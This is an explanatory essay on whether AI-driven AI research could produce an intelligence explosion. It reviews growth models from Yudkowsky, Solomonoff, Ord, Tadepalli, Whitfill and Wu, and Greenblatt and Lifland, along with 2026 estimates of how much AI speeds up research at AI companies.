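Yudkowsky put the argument in a few lines in 1996, which Hutter quotes. Suppose chip designers double computing speed every two years. AI systems as good as the human designers then take over the work, and run on the computers they design. They finish the first doubling in two years. They now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on:

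2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Speed would increase without limit as the four years ran out. The tenth doubling would come about a day and a half before the end and make the designers 1,024 times faster than at the start. The designers would notice no acceleration, because each doubling would still take two years by their own clocks. Physics probably forbids the infinite speed needed to complete the series, but a thousandfold gain in four years would still be dramatic.

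The idea goes back to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), where the AI researchers become more numerous instead of faster. In the model, a fixed yearly budget buys artificial computer scientists at the current cost of computing. That cost halves every four years when only humans are working to reduce it, but halves in two years once the artificial community is as large as the human one.

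This model reaches infinity in about 11 years if a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth as many researchers as the human community has, and in about four and a half years if it buys as many as the whole community. Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, because they depend on new technologies always arriving to make computing cheaper. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within those 11 years. The researchers in his model need new hardware, though, so they gain memory and parallel capacity as well as speed.

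### Where the series can fail

The argument assumes that faster computers make the research faster. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, or received sealed computers from ten years in the future. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect chip progress to fall back to its old level in the first case or speed up tenfold in the second. The engineers would still think at the same speed, so the series can start only once the thinking runs on the new chips.

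It also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one took twice as much work as the last, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and doublings would go on taking two years. The real increase seems to have been smaller. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over roughly twenty doublings, that is about 15% more work each time, which would lengthen the series from 4 years to about 4.7. So harder research alone wouldn't stop the acceleration, unless the work grows much faster as chips approach their physical limits.

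Speed doesn't have to double each time either. Ord recounts a calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which the design times still add up to about 3.3 years if the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first. If it is only *n* times as fast, the design times are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

The weakest assumption is that all of the work speeds up. If the first doubling takes 18 months of research and six months of chipmaking, and faster thinking shortens only the research, successive doublings take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, approaching six. In ten years the designers would complete 14 doublings, making their computers about 16,000 times faster. At the original pace they would complete five, a 32-fold gain. The acceleration is very large, but speed never becomes infinite because every doubling still takes more than six months.

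### Growth models

Recent work mostly concerns better software on a fixed stock of hardware, because software can improve without new factories. The models come from the economics of growth. In the form Ord presents,

rate of progress = *k* × *A*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + λ − β

*A* is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work it does per unit of hardware, and *k* is a constant that depends on the amount of hardware. Doubling *A* doubles the supply of AI research labour.

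The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7). A single fast researcher largely avoids this duplication.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make percentage gains 71% as quickly after each doubling of efficiency as they did before it. A doubling of *A* therefore speeds progress by a factor of 2^λ and slows it by a factor of 2^β. When λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. In Yudkowsky's series, λ is 1 and β is 0, so *r* is 2.

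The table takes λ as 0.7 and assumes that the first doubling lasts a year.

| | β = 0.5, *r* = 1.2 | β = 0.7, *r* = 1 | β = 0.9, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| First ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Infinity after | 7.7 years | never | never |

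Whether growth explodes or slows therefore depends on small differences in the exponents, which nobody can measure that finely. Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when *r* is. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past software progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Most of the ranges around these estimates include 1.

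Ord adds that even a good measurement wouldn't settle whether growth reaches infinity, because it would cover only a limited period. The answer depends on how *A* behaves all the way up, and growth that is slow at one stage can speed up later.

### Why the rounds have to keep getting shorter

In the equation above, each improvement starts to help at once. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds, since someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

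Restoring the separate rounds greatly changes the result. Suppose *A* starts at 2 and grows at a rate of *A*² per year. The continuous equation reaches infinity after six months. If the gain arrives once a year instead, *A* grows to 6 (2 + 4) after one year, 42 (6 + 36) after two, 1,806 after three, and about 3.3 million after four. This growth is faster than any exponential, but *A* is finite in every year.

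Ord proves that *A* can reach infinity in a finite time only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and *A* grows without bound. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on have no finite total, so *A* never reaches infinity, however much each round achieves. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years, and then adding just 1 to *A* each time is enough. Whether *A* reaches infinity therefore depends far more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one adds.

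Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds. But a better scaffold is only a small part of better AI research, and rewriting it repeatedly would soon stop helping. Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that make training itself faster, which would shorten generation times for a while. Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum even then.

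Growth would then probably start at the pace that human researchers set, accelerate as AI takes over their work, continue at a much faster but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. Ord warns that this could still be dangerous. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of AI progress into each year.

Training is computation, so a machine that already had unlimited speed could finish any training run that fits in memory almost instantly, and each round of the loop could be almost arbitrarily short. But more speed would not help that machine, so it would gain from the loop only if the new systems were better in some way other than speed.

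### More labour or better minds

Ord says these models describe an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. They assume that research labour is just a quantity. If so, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. Replacing the students with one very fast student doesn't obviously make it more plausible.

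Fast, abundant researchers could work on more intelligent successors instead of efficiency. The statistician I. J. Good had such successors in mind in 1965 when he introduced the term "intelligence explosion". Ord agrees and treats the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers would presumably choose the best mix of the two. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us how much intelligence a thousand years of such work would produce. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this doesn't follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

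Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Neither can replace the other. If AI can do half the tasks and people must do the rest, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold at Tadepalli's central setting, and twofold if no task can make up for another. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same hardware has to cover more work.

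Using recent trends, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration held in 49% of the runs. The efficiency condition was usually the weaker of the two. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one.

With unlimited speed and enough memory to hold the AI researchers, there would be no shortage of AI labour, so only the capability condition would matter. That condition held in 85% of the runs. This result gives some support to the view that speed is enough, but it depends on AI continuing to take over research tasks at roughly its recent pace. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments.

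Progress might also speed up in some subjects and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding faster algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, which they think are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mainly in software, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the results. A narrow system might still discover something that helps everywhere, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

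Any such process would probably meet a ceiling at some point. Apart from the limits on even a perfect reasoner, Ord lists several lower ones:

- the energy and matter within reach, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars
- the kind of hardware, since the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows
- the kind of algorithm, since the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the same computation
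- the training data, which lack much that people never put into words
- the first system in the chain, whose own weaknesses might stop the process early

Ord points out that different explosions could therefore end at different levels of intelligence, and that none need end in perfect rationality.

Fixed memory also limits how far a machine can improve itself. Only a finite number of programs fit in that memory, so any given measure has a highest score that self-improvement cannot exceed. With unlimited speed and a suitable test, brute-force search would find a program that achieves that score without any self-improvement.

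### Whether experiments hold back AI research

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas on computers. If AI systems did the thinking fifty times faster but had no more chips for experiments, progress might speed up much less than fiftyfold. Eth and Davidson find possible ways around this problem and around the months that training takes. Researchers could run smaller experiments, for example, or choose them more carefully, though how far that can go is disputed.

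Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computation from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to pay over that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computation per employee, computation and labour can probably replace each other. Whitfill and Wu measured how easily they do so with the elasticity of substitution. An intelligence explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1, because extra thinking can then make up for scarce computation well enough. If it is below 1, scarce computation eventually stops the explosion unless ideas get easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

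Their first estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in pay relative to the price of computation went with about 28% more computation per employee. For the second, they counted only experiments near the size of the leading models and asked how many a company could afford. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive. The estimate then fell to about zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

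The two estimates come from the same 27 yearly observations but support opposite conclusions. The second also relies on Whitfill and Wu's guess, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computation as training. They say that this result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year, and final training runs 10%.

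Since the data don't settle the question, Greenblatt and Lifland offer a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. NormalCorp is an AI company with 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 workers, all as good as the best human researchers, and fifty years. Each company has the same total computation to use in its allotted time.

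Most people would expect SlowCorp to get far less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. They argue that if losing that much labour and time slows progress by a factor of ten, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by about as much. They expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is twenty times. Anyone who thinks the slowdown would be crippling but the speedup nearly useless has to explain why human thinking speed is special.

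One possible explanation is that a company that has balanced its spending on staff and chips might lose a lot if either were cut sharply, but gain little if either were greatly increased. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that the computation available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and the field has kept advancing, so there is probably no narrow range in which the two are in balance. That is reasonable, but staff and computation both grew over those years, so it doesn't show what happens when only the thinking speeds up. Part of SlowCorp's trouble would also come from using methods designed for a different mix of people and chips, which wouldn't give AutomatedCorp a corresponding advantage.

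To achieve a twentyfold gain, AutomatedCorp would also have to learn much more from each experiment than people do now. If its researchers ran the same experiments as before and only thought fifty times faster, they would reach that gain only if waiting for results took up no more than about 3% of today's research time. Unlimited speed would mostly remove this problem, because experiments on AI systems are themselves computation. Only experiments too large for the machine's memory would remain out of reach.

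### How much AI speeds up AI research

By 2026 AI companies were using their own models heavily, and Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that some had published. In a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that it made them roughly four times as productive. The company's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

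None of these figures measures how much faster research goes. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

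They use it anyway to check whether the loop can sustain itself. In past data, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort went with doubling the efficiency. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, a doubling of efficiency must more than double research effort. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, a doubling of efficiency corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

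Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI probably helped its engineers little. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.5, and growth would slow without more people and chips.

That 9% is an average, and the gain per point seems to be rising. If the first eight points had made researchers only 10% more productive and the last eight had produced the rest of the gain, each of the last eight would have added about 17%, which is above the 15% threshold. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But if companies now use far more AI labour in research to get the same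 yearly gain in efficiency, the return on that labour has fallen and the threshold is higher than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research spending, because outsiders can't estimate either with confidence.
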